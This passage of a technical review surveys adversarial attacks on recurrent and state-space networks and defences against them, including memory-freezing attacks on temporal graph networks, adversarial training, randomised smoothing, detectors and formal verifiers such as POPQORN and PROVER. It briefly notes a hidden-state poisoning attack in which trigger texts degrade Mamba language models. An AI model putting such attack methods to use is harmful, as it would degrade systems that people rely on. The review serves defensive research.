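In some graphs the links themselves are the time series. Each comment that a user posts on a social network, for example, adds a link between the user and the post at a certain moment. Temporal graph networks predict future links or classify nodes from such a stream. Many of them keep a memory vector for every node, which works like the hidden state of a recurrent network. When a new link appears between nodes $u$ and $v$, the model forms a message from the two memories and the time since their last update, and usually a GRU combines the messages with the old memory:

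$$s_u^{+} = \mathrm{GRU}(s_u, m_u)$$

where $m_u$ summarises the messages that reach $u$. A false link can thus affect a node long after it appeared, and other nodes through later messages. Adding links is also realistic here, since anyone can open an account and post.

According to the review in *Leveraging Vulnerabilities in Temporal Graph Neural Networks via Strategic High-Impact Assaults* (2025), the first attacks treated a temporal graph as a series of snapshots. One of them chose changes greedily at each time step and ignored how the steps affect each other. *Spear and Shield* (2023) instead poisoned continuous-time graphs to attack link prediction, including in models with a recurrent memory. *LoReTTA* (Pal, Bachina and colleagues, 2025), also a poisoning attack, lowered performance by an average of 29.47% across four datasets and four models. To keep its false links plausible, it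 draws their times from the same distribution as those of real links and joins only nodes that were active around that time.

These poisoning attacks assume that the attacker can inspect the training record and insert links at past moments. *MemFreezing* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who sees the graph only up to the present and can't change earlier events. Under this restriction, earlier graph attacks reduced accuracy at first, but the effect soon faded because each new link added new information to the memories.

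The attack by Dai and colleagues tries to make the memories stop responding to updates. A single altered memory doesn't stay fixed for long, because messages from ordinary neighbours keep changing it. But when they gave a node and two of its neighbours the same memory, all three soon settled into a nearly constant state and stayed there through later updates. The attack uses false nodes or links to push such groups towards this state. It also simulates neighbours that the targeted nodes might acquire later, and favours changes that would freeze those neighbours' memories too.

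Freezing resembles pushing the one-bit recurrent unit to its other resting point, because it moves a group of memories to a state that their own messages then maintain. The effects of ordinary false links fade, as small disturbances to that unit do.

Dai and colleagues report that their attack did longer-lasting damage than earlier attacks across several models and datasets, even with defences in place. Their preliminary test is less informative. They set every memory in the network to zero at every step and found that accuracy fell over time. This shows that the models need their memories, but a few false links could not cause nearly as much disruption. The main attack requires access to the model's weights and current memories, but not to the future of the graph.

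## Training and designing recurrent networks to resist perturbation

The most widely used defence, adversarial training, trains a network on attacks against itself. In the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, it solves

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x+\delta), y) \right]$$

For each batch of sequences, PGD approximates the inner maximum by searching for input perturbations that increase the current network's loss. The optimiser then works on the outer problem as in ordinary training, updating the weights $\theta$ on the perturbed inputs with the original targets. The network therefore learns to resist the perturbations PGD finds, which may not be the worst ones. The method also assumes that the target stays correct when the input changes by $\varepsilon$, which is doubtful for river forecasts.

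Each PGD step requires a forward and a backward pass over the whole sequence, so training with ten steps takes about eleven times as much computation as usual. A plain RNN, LSTM or GRU also has to process the time steps one after another in every pass, whereas a state-space model with a linear update can process them in parallel. FreeAT reduces the computation by using each backward pass to update both the perturbation and the weights. YOPO reduces it by making few full passes and refining the perturbation between them using only the first layer.

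### What state-space models gain from adversarial training

Qi, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models*, trained five models in this way. S4, DSS and S5 update their state with fixed coefficients, Mamba lets the input set them, and Mega adds attention, the mechanism that transformers use to compare all positions in a sequence. The data were images fed in pixel by pixel, so a small colour photograph from the CIFAR-10 dataset became a sequence of 1,024 steps. Besides PGD training, they tried TRADES, which trains on clean inputs and penalises any difference between the clean and the perturbed output. They tested the models with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, one of which needs no gradient. Accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent, was:

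| Model | Ordinary training, clean | PGD training, clean | PGD training, AutoAttack | TRADES, clean | TRADES, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4 | 78.8 | 64.7 | 30.9 | 63.9 | 30.6 |
| DSS | 76.0 | 64.9 | 31.7 | 65.1 | 32.6 |
| S5 | 70.3 | 53.9 | 28.9 | 57.7 | 26.6 |
| Mamba | 72.6 | 58.7 | 33.1 | 60.9 | 29.9 |
| Mega | 79.1 | 72.5 | 25.8 | 71.0 | 37.5 |

After ordinary training, AutoAttack reduced every model's accuracy to below 1%, so adversarial training clearly helped. But PGD training lowered clean accuracy by 6.5 to 16.4 percentage points. Image classifiers have a similar problem, and *VanillaBench* (2026) still finds a substantial loss of clean accuracy when it compares robust models with ordinary ones of the same architecture.

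Qi and colleagues conclude that attention helps most and that input-dependent coefficients don't help. The AutoAttack results support the first conclusion only for TRADES. With PGD training, Mamba had the highest accuracy under AutoAttack and Mega the lowest. Mega had the highest accuracy, 40.5%, against the ten-step PGD attack used in training, but it lost 15 points under AutoAttack, while Mamba lost three. Mega also overfitted, as its accuracy under PGD peaked in the 39th pass through the training data and then fell to 30.7%, although it kept improving on the attacked training images. The table shows each model at its best point in training, which the researchers picked using the test images, so it somewhat overstates the models' accuracy.

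The same problem was extreme on handwritten digits. After PGD training, S4 correctly classified 53% of clean digits, 99.9% of digits attacked with PGD and 0.3% of those attacked with AutoAttack. A model that does better on attacked digits than on clean ones has probably learned to recognise traces of the attack, which depend on the correct label. Training with TRADES avoided this for S4, which reached 99% on clean digits and 89% under AutoAttack, but Mega reached only 11% under AutoAttack even with TRADES.

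The shortcuts gave weaker protection. On CIFAR-10, models trained with FreeAT had 12 to 17% accuracy under AutoAttack, and those trained with YOPO had 24 to 29%. On the digits, YOPO failed, and all five models ended at 11.35%, the accuracy of always predicting "1".

To explain the differences, Qi and colleagues measured how far the internal sequences for clean and attacked inputs diverged in each part of the network. The state-space part widened the gap in every model, by a factor of more than 40 in Mamba after TRADES training. Linear layers and attention narrowed it.

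Their theory is less convincing. It states that a model with fixed coefficients can't push its error under attack below a certain floor. But the floor is proportional to the squared average of the perturbation, which an attacker can make zero, and it depends on weights that training can shrink. For Mamba, they argue that the coefficient

$$\bar{B} = (e^{\Delta A} - I)(\Delta A)^{-1} \Delta B$$

grows without limit as the step size $\Delta$ approaches zero. In fact $e^{\Delta A} - I$ is then almost equal to $\Delta A$, so the first two factors cancel and $\bar{B}$ shrinks to zero along with $\Delta B$. The 40-fold growth is real but needs another explanation. One candidate is that Mamba multiplies several quantities that all depend on the input, so a single perturbation changes all of them at once.

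Based on these measurements, Qi and colleagues added a small module that rescales and shifts each output of the state-space part by amounts computed from that output. With TRADES training, this raised DSS's accuracy from 65.1 to 69.4% on clean images and from 32.6 to 37.6% under AutoAttack, level with Mega. With PGD training, the same module raised accuracy under PGD attack but lowered it under AutoAttack, from 31.7 to 28.5%.

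AutoAttack had full access to the trained weights. Adversarial training adds no separate component for an attacker to bypass, so this counts as a test against an attacker who knows the defence.

### Mamba-type models and forecasters since 2025

*Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (2026) found that short trigger texts can overwrite the hidden state and severely degrade Mamba, but not transformers. This suggests that models like Mamba need a defence against such attacks.

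The closest recent test of a defence is on Spacetime, a forecaster built on the state-space design that preceded Mamba. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, paired it with a detector that raises an alarm when the data look suspicious. Instead of a norm budget, their attacker has to stay below the alarm threshold. The attacker knows the forecaster, the detector and the threshold, and takes PGD steps until the next one would set off the alarm. To defend the forecaster, they trained it on clean data first and then fine-tuned it on attacked inputs with the true future values as targets. Mean absolute errors on three datasets were:

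| Dataset | Before, clean | Before, attacked | After, clean | After, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco traffic | 0.0121 | 0.0692 | 0.0127 | 0.0655 |
| River flow | 10.62 | 12.06 | 7.35 | 10.10 |
| US births | 379.1 | 380.3 | 366.1 | 367.2 |

Fine-tuning reduced the error under attack in all three cases, but only the traffic result looks like added robustness, and there the attack still multiplied the error by five. On river flow, the attack added 1.44 to the error before fine-tuning and 2.75 afterwards. The error under attack fell because the fine-tuned model was more accurate without the attack, which Anand and Pappas attribute to less overfitting. Fine-tuning on clean data for the same time would show how much of the gain comes from training on attacks. On births, the attack barely affected even the original model.

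PGD was also a weak attack. Anand and Pappas built a gradient-free attack that rescales the input so that the forecast error stays below the threshold. With a simpler detector, it raised the undefended model's traffic error to 0.261, compared with 0.069 for PGD. On these three datasets they ran it only on the undefended models, so the fine-tuned models have not been tested against the strongest attack available.

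### Contraction and Lipschitz bounds

Instead of training a network to resist particular attacks, a designer can limit how strongly it reacts to any change. Two properties matter here. A network is contracting if, for any input sequence, two runs from different starting states $a$ and $b$ approach each other at least at a fixed exponential rate:

$$\| h_t^a - h_t^b \| \le K \alpha^t \| a - b \|, \qquad 0 \le \alpha < 1$$

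This is a stronger version of the echo state property and, like it, sets no limit on the damage while an attack lasts. For that one needs a Lipschitz bound $\gamma$ on the whole map from input sequence to output sequence:

$$\| y - y' \|_2 \le \gamma \, \| x - x' \|_2$$

where the norms add up the squares over all time steps. A linear unit with $h_t = w h_{t-1} + 0.5\, x_t$ that outputs its own state is contracting for both $w = 0.9$ and $w = 0.99$, but the smallest valid $\gamma$ is 5 in the first case and 50 in the second.

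The bound holds for every attack, but it may be loose for the attack of interest. Suppose $w = 0.9$ and the attacker changes each of 50 inputs by 0.01, which has an $L_2$ size of 0.071. The bound then limits the change in the output sequence to $5 \times 0.071 = 0.35$. The largest change such an attack can cause is about 0.30 over the whole sequence, but only 0.05 in the final output. If the attacker can change each input by up to a fixed amount, the bound also grows with the square root of the sequence's length.

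Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, describe a family of networks that have both properties however one sets their trainable parameters. At each step the network computes

$$w_t = \sigma(D_{11} w_t + C_1 h_t + D_{12} x_t + b_w)$$
$$h_{t+1} = A h_t + B_1 w_t + B_2 x_t + b_h, \qquad y_t = C_2 h_t + D_{21} w_t + D_{22} x_t + b_y$$

The vector $w_t$ holds the outputs of the nonlinear units. It appears on both sides of the first equation, so computing it means solving for the units' equilibrium, which gives the network its name. If $D_{11}$ has nonzero entries only below its diagonal, each unit depends only on the ones before it, and the network can compute them in order without solving for an equilibrium. Revay and colleagues report that this simpler version often works about as well.

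Contraction and the Lipschitz bound both follow if certain matrices built from the weights are positive definite. Earlier methods enforced such conditions during training by solving a constrained optimisation problem, which was too slow for large networks. Revay and colleagues instead train free parameters, such as a matrix $V$, and compute the network's weights from them. The conditions hold for any choice of these parameters because $V V^\top$ plus a small positive multiple of the identity is always positive definite. Similarly, for a single linear unit, one could train an unrestricted number $v$ and set the recurrent weight to $w = \tanh(v)$, which keeps $w$ between −1 and 1. With this parameterisation, any standard training method works, and the network satisfies the chosen bound throughout training. Even random parameters give a contracting network, so the method can also generate echo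 state networks.

Limiting a model's sensitivity to $\gamma$ can make it less flexible. If a real system can respond to some input change with an output change five times as large, a model with $\gamma = 2$ will miss at least three fifths of that response, however long it trains. However, a limit above the system's true sensitivity excludes only models that overreact. Revay and colleagues cite experiments in which such limits improved accuracy on new data. In practice, one would train models with several values of $\gamma$ and choose the smallest value that doesn't noticeably worsen forecasts on unperturbed inputs.

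The bound is a theorem about the network, so it holds even if an attacker knows about the defence. Anand and Pappas show that in a simplified linear version of the forecaster Spacetime, such a bound would have to control the largest singular value of $H$, the matrix that maps the input to the forecast. This value is exactly the worst error that a perturbation of $L_2$ size 1 can cause. It can grow exponentially with the length of the input if the part that reads the input is unstable, and with the forecast horizon if the part that feeds predictions back is unstable.

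### Penalising Lyapunov exponents

A softer approach is to discourage sensitivity during training without forbidding it. The penalty that Kuehn and Wöhrer added to the training loss of their neural ODEs is the average over the training inputs of

$$\max\{ \lambda_{max}([0, T_1]),\, 0.05 \}$$

where $\lambda_{max}$ is the largest finite-time Lyapunov exponent up to time $T_1$. Exponents below 0.05 have no effect on training. As in their first model, a penalty over the whole run brought little benefit in a second one, whose weights change over time, while a penalty on the first 60% of the run widened the uncertain band between the classes. Restricting the penalty also saves time. Training needs the derivative of a derivative, and the computation for this grows with the square of $T_1$.

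The calculation carries over to a recurrent network, where the exponent comes from a product of Jacobians. Researchers have already adjusted Lyapunov exponents while training RNNs to keep gradients from vanishing or exploding. Penalising only the early part works for a neural ODE because the whole input is the starting state, so every perturbation passes through the early dynamics. But a recurrent network receives new input at every step, so the penalty would miss a perturbation of the last reading, and in most forecasters the last readings matter most. A recurrent version would have to penalise the sensitivity of the output to each input, including the effect of $W_{in}$ and the readout, which would make it close to an ordinary penalty on input gradients.

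Kuehn and Wöhrer ran no attacks, so they did not test the penalty against an attacker who knows about it.

### Randomised smoothing of forecasts

Randomised smoothing works with an already trained model and makes its answer an average over noisy copies of the input. *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* adapts it to forecasters such as DeepAR that produce many sampled futures:

1. Add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every past value.
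2. Run the forecaster on the noisy series and draw one future.
3. Repeat, and treat the collected futures as the forecast.

Small perturbations matter less because the noise partly masks them. The guarantee is that a perturbation of $L_2$ size $\eta$ changes the distribution of each future value by at most $C\eta$, for some constant $C$. The change is measured by the Wasserstein distance, which is the average shift of the distribution's quantiles. If the smoothed forecast is a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, the formula for $C$ reduces to $s / \sigma$ for very small perturbations, where $\sigma$ is the noise level. More noise therefore strengthens the guarantee, unless it also makes the forecast much more uncertain. The paper proves that $C$ is finite under mild conditions but gives no values for its trained models, so the practical evidence of their robustness comes from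 testing them with attacks.

Those tests used DeepAR and the reparametrisation attack of Dang-Nhu and colleagues. The noise was proportional to each value, with $\sigma = 0.5$ (0.1 for electricity). The researchers also trained a second set of models on data with 10% noise. In the table, the attack targets the first forecast step and has a relative size of 0.6, which for traffic is about 6% per hour if spread evenly over the four days of input. Each cell gives the error relative to the size of the series, before and after the attack:

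| Dataset | Ordinary | Smoothing | Noise in training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rates | 0.008 → 0.178 | 0.015 → 0.154 | 0.013 → 0.064 | 0.014 → 0.063 |
| M4 daily series | 0.018 → 0.254 | 0.026 → 0.226 | 0.027 → 0.119 | 0.028 → 0.124 |
| Traffic | 0.146 → 0.467 | 0.196 → 0.412 | 0.149 → 0.359 | 0.186 → 0.356 |
| Electricity | 0.071 → 0.472 | 0.066 → 0.474 | 0.069 → 0.239 | 0.065 → 0.241 |

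Smoothing alone reduced the error under attack by 11 to 13% on three datasets and not at all on electricity, where the noise was weaker. It also raised the error of the clean traffic forecast by a third. Training with noise helped much more, cutting the error under attack by 23 to 64%, and it doesn't require PGD. This advantage disappeared on some datasets at the largest attack sizes. On traffic, at a relative attack size of 1.4, training with noise no longer helped and smoothing alone had the lowest error, 0.49 against 0.57.

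The attack used samples from the smoothed model itself, so the attacker knew the defence. Smoothing makes forecasting slower. An ordinary DeepAR model processes the history once and starts every sampled future from the same hidden state, while the smoothed model has to process the history again for every sample. In these tests the history was four times as long as the forecast, so smoothing took nearly five times as many steps.

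A variant protects against a single false reading that arrives after the first forecast. It adds noise to the new reading and to the predictions the model feeds back to itself, but not to the older history. When the researchers multiplied the newest exchange rate by ten, the forecast changed by 39% without a defence, 35% with this smoothing, 19% with noise in training and 18% with both. Smoothing alone made forecasts less consistent when the new reading was correct, changing them by 2.4% instead of 0.3%.

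### Detection and input cleaning

A defender can also leave the model unchanged and try to detect or remove the perturbation. In *Defense Methods Against Adversarial Examples for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2019) tested this on an LSTM that recognises malware from the sequence of requests a program makes to the operating system. The attacker inserts up to 93 extra requests in a window of 140 and removes none, so the malware still works. With no defence, these attacks succeeded almost every time.

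Their own method, sequence squeezing, merges requests with similar meanings and so halves the vocabulary from 314 to 157. It classifies each sequence before and after merging and raises an alarm if the two scores differ by more than 0.18. Other methods replace the sequence with its nearest neighbour in the training data, combine nine networks that read different stretches of the sequence, or look for runs of five requests that occur only in attacked sequences. For each defence, Rosenberg and colleagues also designed attacks that take it into account. The table gives the percentage of attacks stopped:

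| Defence | White-box, unaware of the defence | Black-box | White-box, aware of the defence | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence squeezing | 87 | 49 | 39 | 90.8 |
| Nearest neighbour | 89 | 56 | 12 | 87.9 |
| Nine networks | 86 | 57 | 23 | 92.3 |
| Suspicious runs | 75 | 75 | 12 | 91.8 |
| Adversarial training | 48 | 12 | 11 | 91.8 |

The abstract's claim that the methods cut the success of attacks from 99.9% to 15% holds only if the attacker ignores the defence. An attacker who knows about sequence squeezing can insert only requests that survive the merging and repeat the attack until both scores look harmless. This succeeded 61% of the time when Rosenberg and colleagues allowed up to ten attempts, and more attempts might raise that rate. The poor result for adversarial training is weak evidence against the method as described above, because they generated the attacked examples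 once, on the original network, and did not update them as the network changed.

Squeezing depends on a discrete vocabulary and has no exact counterpart for sensor data. *SpectralGuard* proposes a detector for attacks that collapse the memory of state-space models. For forecasting, Anand and Pappas's work on detectors gives a better idea of what an informed attacker can still do. Their fine-tuned forecaster of hourly electricity demand had an error of about 46 kilowatts on clean data. When a neural network checked whether the input looked normal, an attacker could raise the error to 225 kilowatts without triggering an alarm. PGD raised it to only 108 kilowatts when the detector was a simple check of the readings against earlier forecasts.

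Anand and Pappas nevertheless prefer the neural detector, because the attacker caused less error per unit of perturbation with it (0.35) than with the simple check (0.46). But their threat model lets the attacker use any perturbation that escapes detection, so total error is the relevant measure, and it was lower with the simple check. The simple check also raised two or three false alarms a year, compared with four or five a month for the neural detector.

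## Proving that a recurrent network withstands every small perturbation

A failed attack doesn't prove that a network is robust, because even PGD tries only some of the infinitely many allowed perturbations. A certificate covers all of them, for one input and one budget. If $z_j$ is the model's score for the correct class $j$, a certificate proves that

$$z_j(x+\delta) - z_i(x+\delta) > 0 \quad \text{for every } \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon \text{ and every other class } i$$

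The proof does not cover larger perturbation budgets or other inputs. A verifier works on an ordinary trained network, unlike built-in Lipschitz bounds or randomised smoothing, which change the model to obtain a guarantee.

### Pushing a box through time

The simplest verifier is interval bound propagation. For a tanh network it works as follows:

1. Replace each input value $x$ with the interval from $x-\varepsilon$ to $x+\varepsilon$. Together the intervals form a box that contains every allowed input.
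2. For each hidden unit, compute the smallest and largest total input that the box allows.
3. Apply tanh to both ends. Because tanh always increases, the results enclose the unit's new value.
4. Use the new intervals as the previous hidden state in the next time step, and repeat.
5. After the last step, compute an interval for each class score. If the lowest possible score of the correct class exceeds the highest possible score of every other class, the input is certified.

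Each step is cheap and the result is always valid, but the intervals may be far too wide. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, give an example with two linear units:

$$a_t = 0.6\,(a_{t-1} + b_{t-1}) + 0.5\,x_t, \qquad b_t = 0.6\,(b_{t-1} - a_{t-1}) + 0.5\,x_t$$

Suppose both units start at zero and every input lies between −0.2 and 0.2. After one step the units hold the same number, $h = 0.5\,x_1$, which lies between −0.1 and 0.1. The second step subtracts one from the other. The correct answer and the answer from interval arithmetic are

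$$h - h = 0$$
$$[-0.1,\, 0.1] - [-0.1,\, 0.1] = [-0.2,\, 0.2]$$

The box records each unit's range but not that the two units are equal. It therefore puts $b_2$ between −0.22 and 0.22, although the true limits are −0.1 and 0.1. The box loses the same information again at later steps, and the error compounds. The box reaches ±2.6 after ten steps and about ±4,550 after 50, although both units always stay between −0.61 and 0.61.

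An LSTM's hidden state always stays between −1 and 1, so a box that fills most of that range is useless. Xie and Alanwar construct a two-unit LSTM in which perturbations shift the true states by at most an amount proportional to the budget. Yet for any budget above zero, the box bounding those states eventually becomes at least 0.94 wide. In the LSTMs and GRUs they trained, the boxes stopped being informative after a few dozen steps.

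### Lines around tanh, planes around gates

Most verifiers reduce this loss by storing two linear functions for each unit, one that never exceeds its value and one that never falls below it. They then start from the output and replace each unit with its bounding function, step by step, until only the inputs remain. In the example, this turns $b_1 - a_1$ into $0.5\,x_1 - 0.5\,x_1$, which cancels. For an $L_\infty$ budget, the final bound on a class score has the form

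$$z_i(x+\delta) \le c_i + \varepsilon \sum_t \| q_{i,t} \|_1$$

where $q_{i,t}$ holds the coefficients of the input at step $t$. This resembles the first-order estimate that an attacker gets from the gradient, but it holds for the whole budget and not just for very small changes.

Precision is now lost only at the nonlinear functions. For tanh, the verifier draws one line above the curve and one below it over the range of possible inputs. An LSTM is harder because it computes its hidden state as

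$$h_t = \sigma(o_t) \tanh(c_t)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, $o_t$ is the total input to the output gate and $c_t$ is the memory cell. The product depends on two variables, so its graph is a surface, and the verifier has to enclose it between two planes. The surface is neither convex nor concave, and no simple formula gives the best planes.

Even the best planes can leave a large gap. Suppose $o$ and $c$ both range from −1 to 1. The product is 0.557 at the corner $(1, 1)$ and −0.205 at the opposite corner $(-1, -1)$. A plane's height at the centre is the average of its heights at two opposite corners, so the upper plane must be at least 0.176 high there. The same argument applied to the other two corners shows that the lower plane can be no higher than −0.176 at the centre. The planes therefore leave a gap of at least 0.35 there, where the true value is zero. Halving both ranges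 would reduce the minimum gap to 0.11, so loose bounds at one step make the planes at the next step disproportionately looser.

### From POPQORN to PROVER

Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *POPQORN*, computed the first certified bounds for plain RNNs, LSTMs and GRUs. Their method finds each bounding plane by gradient descent, then uses a binary search to find the largest budget it can certify. They tested it on handwritten digits cut into 4, 7 or 14 strips, which the network read one at a time. For LSTMs with 32 hidden units, the average certified budget and the average size of a successful attack, both measured as the largest change to any pixel, were:

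| Time steps | Certified | Successful attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0202 | 0.2546 | 13 |
| 7 | 0.0165 | 0.2635 | 16 |
| 14 | 0.0099 | 0.3148 | 32 |

The smallest harmful perturbation lies between the certified budget and the size of the perturbation found by the attack. With longer sequences, the certified budget halved, while the attack needed slightly larger changes. The networks therefore show no sign of becoming more fragile, and the drop probably comes from looser bounds. Part of the gap may exist because the attack prioritized success over finding the smallest change.

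POPQORN was also slow. Certifying 1,000 digits took 16 graphics processors about four hours with 4 steps and a day with 14.

*Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced PROVER, which finds the planes faster. PROVER samples 100 points on the surface and uses linear programming to find the closest plane that stays on the correct side of all of them. The plane may still cut through the surface between the sampled points, so it calculates the worst violation exactly, by checking the corners and the places where the derivatives are zero, and shifts the plane by that amount.

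The plane that fits one gate most closely doesn't always give the best bound on the network's output. PROVER therefore refines the planes for each input. It computes five candidates for every bound, one from samples of the whole rectangle and four from samples of triangles within it. Any weighted average of planes that lie below the surface also lies below it, so any choice of weights gives a valid bound. PROVER chooses the weights by gradient descent to raise the lower bound on the difference between the correct class's score and a rival's.

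In a test that perturbed only the first of seven strips, POPQORN took 2,160 seconds per digit, while PROVER took 348 with refinement and 65 without it. When Ryou and colleagues allowed changes of 0.01 to every pixel, refinement raised the share of digits certified from 65% to 95% for a three-layer LSTM with four steps, but only from 56% to 63% for a one-layer LSTM with seven steps.

PROVER was also the first verifier to handle realistic speech classifiers, including the Fourier transform, squaring and logarithm that turn sound into the network's input. For a network that recognises 35 spoken words, it certified 46% of recordings against perturbations of −100 decibels, which is one hundred-thousandth of the recording's loudest sample and less than one step of 16-bit audio. Tracking dependence also helped here. On spoken digits at −80 decibels, the unrefined version certified 70% of recordings,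 but only 20% when Ryou and colleagues used plain intervals for the squaring and the logarithm.

### Star sets for audio classifiers

A star set describes the possible states as a centre plus a weighted sum of fixed directions, with linear limits on the weights. Units that depend on the same input share these weights, so common terms can cancel when one unit is subtracted from another. Pal and Johnson (2023), in *Formal Verification of Long Short-Term Memory based Audio Classifiers*, applied star sets to an LSTM that distinguishes three types of noise, and to an LSTM and a convolutional LSTM trained on recordings of Japanese vowels, 7 to 29 steps long.

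They allowed far larger changes than the other studies, from 50% to 90% of the mean value. When every feature could change at every step, the share of vowel recordings certified for the plain LSTM fell from 75% at the smallest limit to 8% at the largest. Checking the whole test set took about one second.

There are two reasons to doubt these figures. At the smallest budget, Pal and Johnson certified 75% of the recordings when all 12 features could change, but 68% when only one could. Allowing more changes can't make a network more robust, so either the budgets were not comparable or the calculation is wrong. Their formula for multiplying two star sets is also incorrect as printed. It multiplies the centres and keeps the two sets of directions separate, which doubles the number of dimensions and omits the terms in which a change in one gate multiplies the value of the other. An LSTM performs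 such multiplications at every step, so the results can't count as proofs unless the software uses a different formula.

### Flatter planes

*Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents DeepPrism, which changes how the verifier chooses its planes. DeepPrism minimises a weighted sum of the tilt of each plane and the gap between the planes at the centre of the rectangle, which determines the volume between them. This objective splits into one part for each plane, so choosing the planes separately would give the same result, although Lin and colleagues credit the improvement partly to choosing them together. With many samples, PROVER's objective also comes close to minimising the volume, so the improvement probably comes from the preference for flatter planes and from less sampling error.

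On handwritten digits with a budget of 0.012 per pixel, the two verifiers certified these numbers of inputs out of 100, both without refinement:

| Steps | Units per layer | Layers | PROVER | DeepPrism | DeepPrism's time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 1 | 45 | 83 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 32 | 2 | 49 | 68 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 32 | 3 | 25 | 59 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 64 | 1 | 81 | 88 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 128 | 1 | 86 | 93 | 6.2 |
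| 7 | 32 | 1 | 14 | 53 | 3.0 |

The paper doesn't state the unit of time, but seconds per input would fit its limit of 120 seconds per digit.

Lin and colleagues also refined the planes for each input as PROVER does, but with up to 16 rectangles instead of four triangles. The results for speech and text were:

| Task | Budget | PROVER, unrefined | DeepPrism, unrefined | DeepPrism, 16 rectangles | Time, unrefined and refined (s) |
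|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken digits | −80 dB | 70 | 72 | 85 | 21, 292 |
| Spoken words | −100 dB | 44 | 46 | 67 | 15, 458 |
| Spoken words | −80 dB | 3 | 3 | 6 | 15, 682 |
| Film reviews | 0.07 | 48 | 59 | 88 | 23, 233 |

The budget for film reviews applies to the numbers that represent each word, which a real attacker can't change freely.

On speech, the new planes certified at most a few more inputs, and most of the improvement came from refinement. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that once both verifiers refine their planes, DeepPrism is only slightly better and takes longer. Longer sequences also remained harder to certify. With 16 rectangles and a perturbation budget of 0.014, DeepPrism certified 72 of 100 digits for a one-layer LSTM with four steps, but only 32 with seven.

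### Splitting one neuron at a time

A verifier can divide the range instead of fitting better lines or planes over all of it. *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (Lin and Hong, 2026) does this for one hidden unit at one time step. Suppose the unit's total input lies between −0.04 and 0.09 and its activation function is ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The bounding lines over this range are 0.028 apart. If the verifier treats negative and positive inputs as separate cases, ReLU is a straight line in each, so the gap disappears.

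The verifier then carries each case through the remaining steps and certifies the input only if the proof succeeds in both. In an invented example in the paper, the correct class scores at least 0.18 and a rival at most 0.21 before the split, so the proof fails. After the split, the bounds are 0.23 and 0.19 in one case and 0.27 and 0.17 in the other, so the proof succeeds.

Each further split can double the number of cases. To choose where to split, Lin and Hong estimate how much each unit contributes to the correct class's score. They keep the top five units whose range includes zero, and split the earliest first because errors in those units pass through more steps. For tanh, they also split at zero, which tightens the bounding lines but doesn't make them exact. For LSTMs, they choose the split that leaves the least area between the bounding lines.

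They tested plain RNNs with 16 to 128 units on photographs read in 8 to 32 steps and on pen strokes of 30 to 45 steps. For each of 50 inputs, they raised the budget from 0.005 towards 0.1 in steps of 0.001, as measured by the $L_2$ norm at each time step. When bounds based on POPQORN first failed, they tried splitting at that same budget. With 64 units, splitting rescued this many of the 50 proofs:

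| Data | Steps | ReLU | Tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 8 | 32 | 30 |
| Photographs | 12 | 26 | 15 |
| Photographs | 32 | 12 | 4 |
| Pen strokes | 30 | 10 | 9 |
| Pen strokes | 45 | 3 | 6 |

A rescued proof may extend an input's certified budget by as little as 0.001, so these counts don't measure the share of inputs certified at a fixed budget. For LSTMs with 4 to 32 units that read handwritten digits, splitting rescued up to 38 proofs with two steps and up to 15 with seven. Splitting always took longer than the basic method, and the extra time was greater for tanh than for ReLU.

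The method could probably gain more by bounding the difference between two class scores directly, as PROVER does. Comparing the lowest score of one class with the highest score of another ignores that both depend on the same hidden state, so it loses precision in the same way as bounding $h - h$ one term at a time.

### Uncertified inputs, and the size of certified models

If a verifier fails to certify an input, the result is "unknown", because a perturbation may change the answer or the bounds may just be too loose. A successful attack would settle the question by finding such a perturbation. The share of inputs certified is therefore a lower limit on the share that are robust, and the share that survive an attack is an upper limit. Exact methods could close the gap, but Ko and colleagues note that finding the smallest harmful perturbation is NP-hard even for feed-forward ReLU networks,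 so the computation can become impractical as networks grow.

The largest recurrent network in these studies is still one that Ryou and colleagues certified in 2020, an LSTM with four layers of 256 units, or roughly two million weights. It recognises six human activities from up to six seconds of motion-sensor data, with 88% accuracy on clean data. Refinement increased the number of certified inputs at every perturbation budget tested.

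Sequence length may be less of an obstacle for some newer designs. In Mamba and in minGRU, a simplified GRU, the update multiplies each entry of the state by a number between 0 and 1 and adds a term computed from the layer's input. It never subtracts one entry from another, so it can't cause the loss in the two-unit example. The bounds can still be loose because the verifier has to enclose the multipliers and the added terms.

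Xie and Alanwar used this property to certify a document's classification after a perturbed stretch of text is repeated any number of times. The computation required doesn't grow with the number of repetitions. They also trained small models to satisfy such certificates. On one task, minGRU-type models kept more than 80% clean accuracy, and nearly as many documents could be certified as without the added text. Mamba's clean accuracy fell below 78% in two of three training runs.

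### Forecasts and closed loops

A certificate for a forecaster has to bound how far the forecast can move when the input is perturbed. Ko and colleagues restricted POPQORN to classifiers because it is less clear what counts as a mistake in other tasks. But bound propagation works on any output, and the final interval it computes for a forecaster is the certified range of the forecast.

Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*, certified an RNN that predicts liquid levels in a simulated system of tanks. They calculate a Lipschitz bound $L$ for the output after a fixed number of steps. Unlike the bound in recurrent equilibrium networks, it also covers errors in the starting state $h_0$:

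$$\| y - y' \|_2 \le L \sqrt{\| x - x' \|_2^2 + \| h_0 - h_0' \|_2^2}$$
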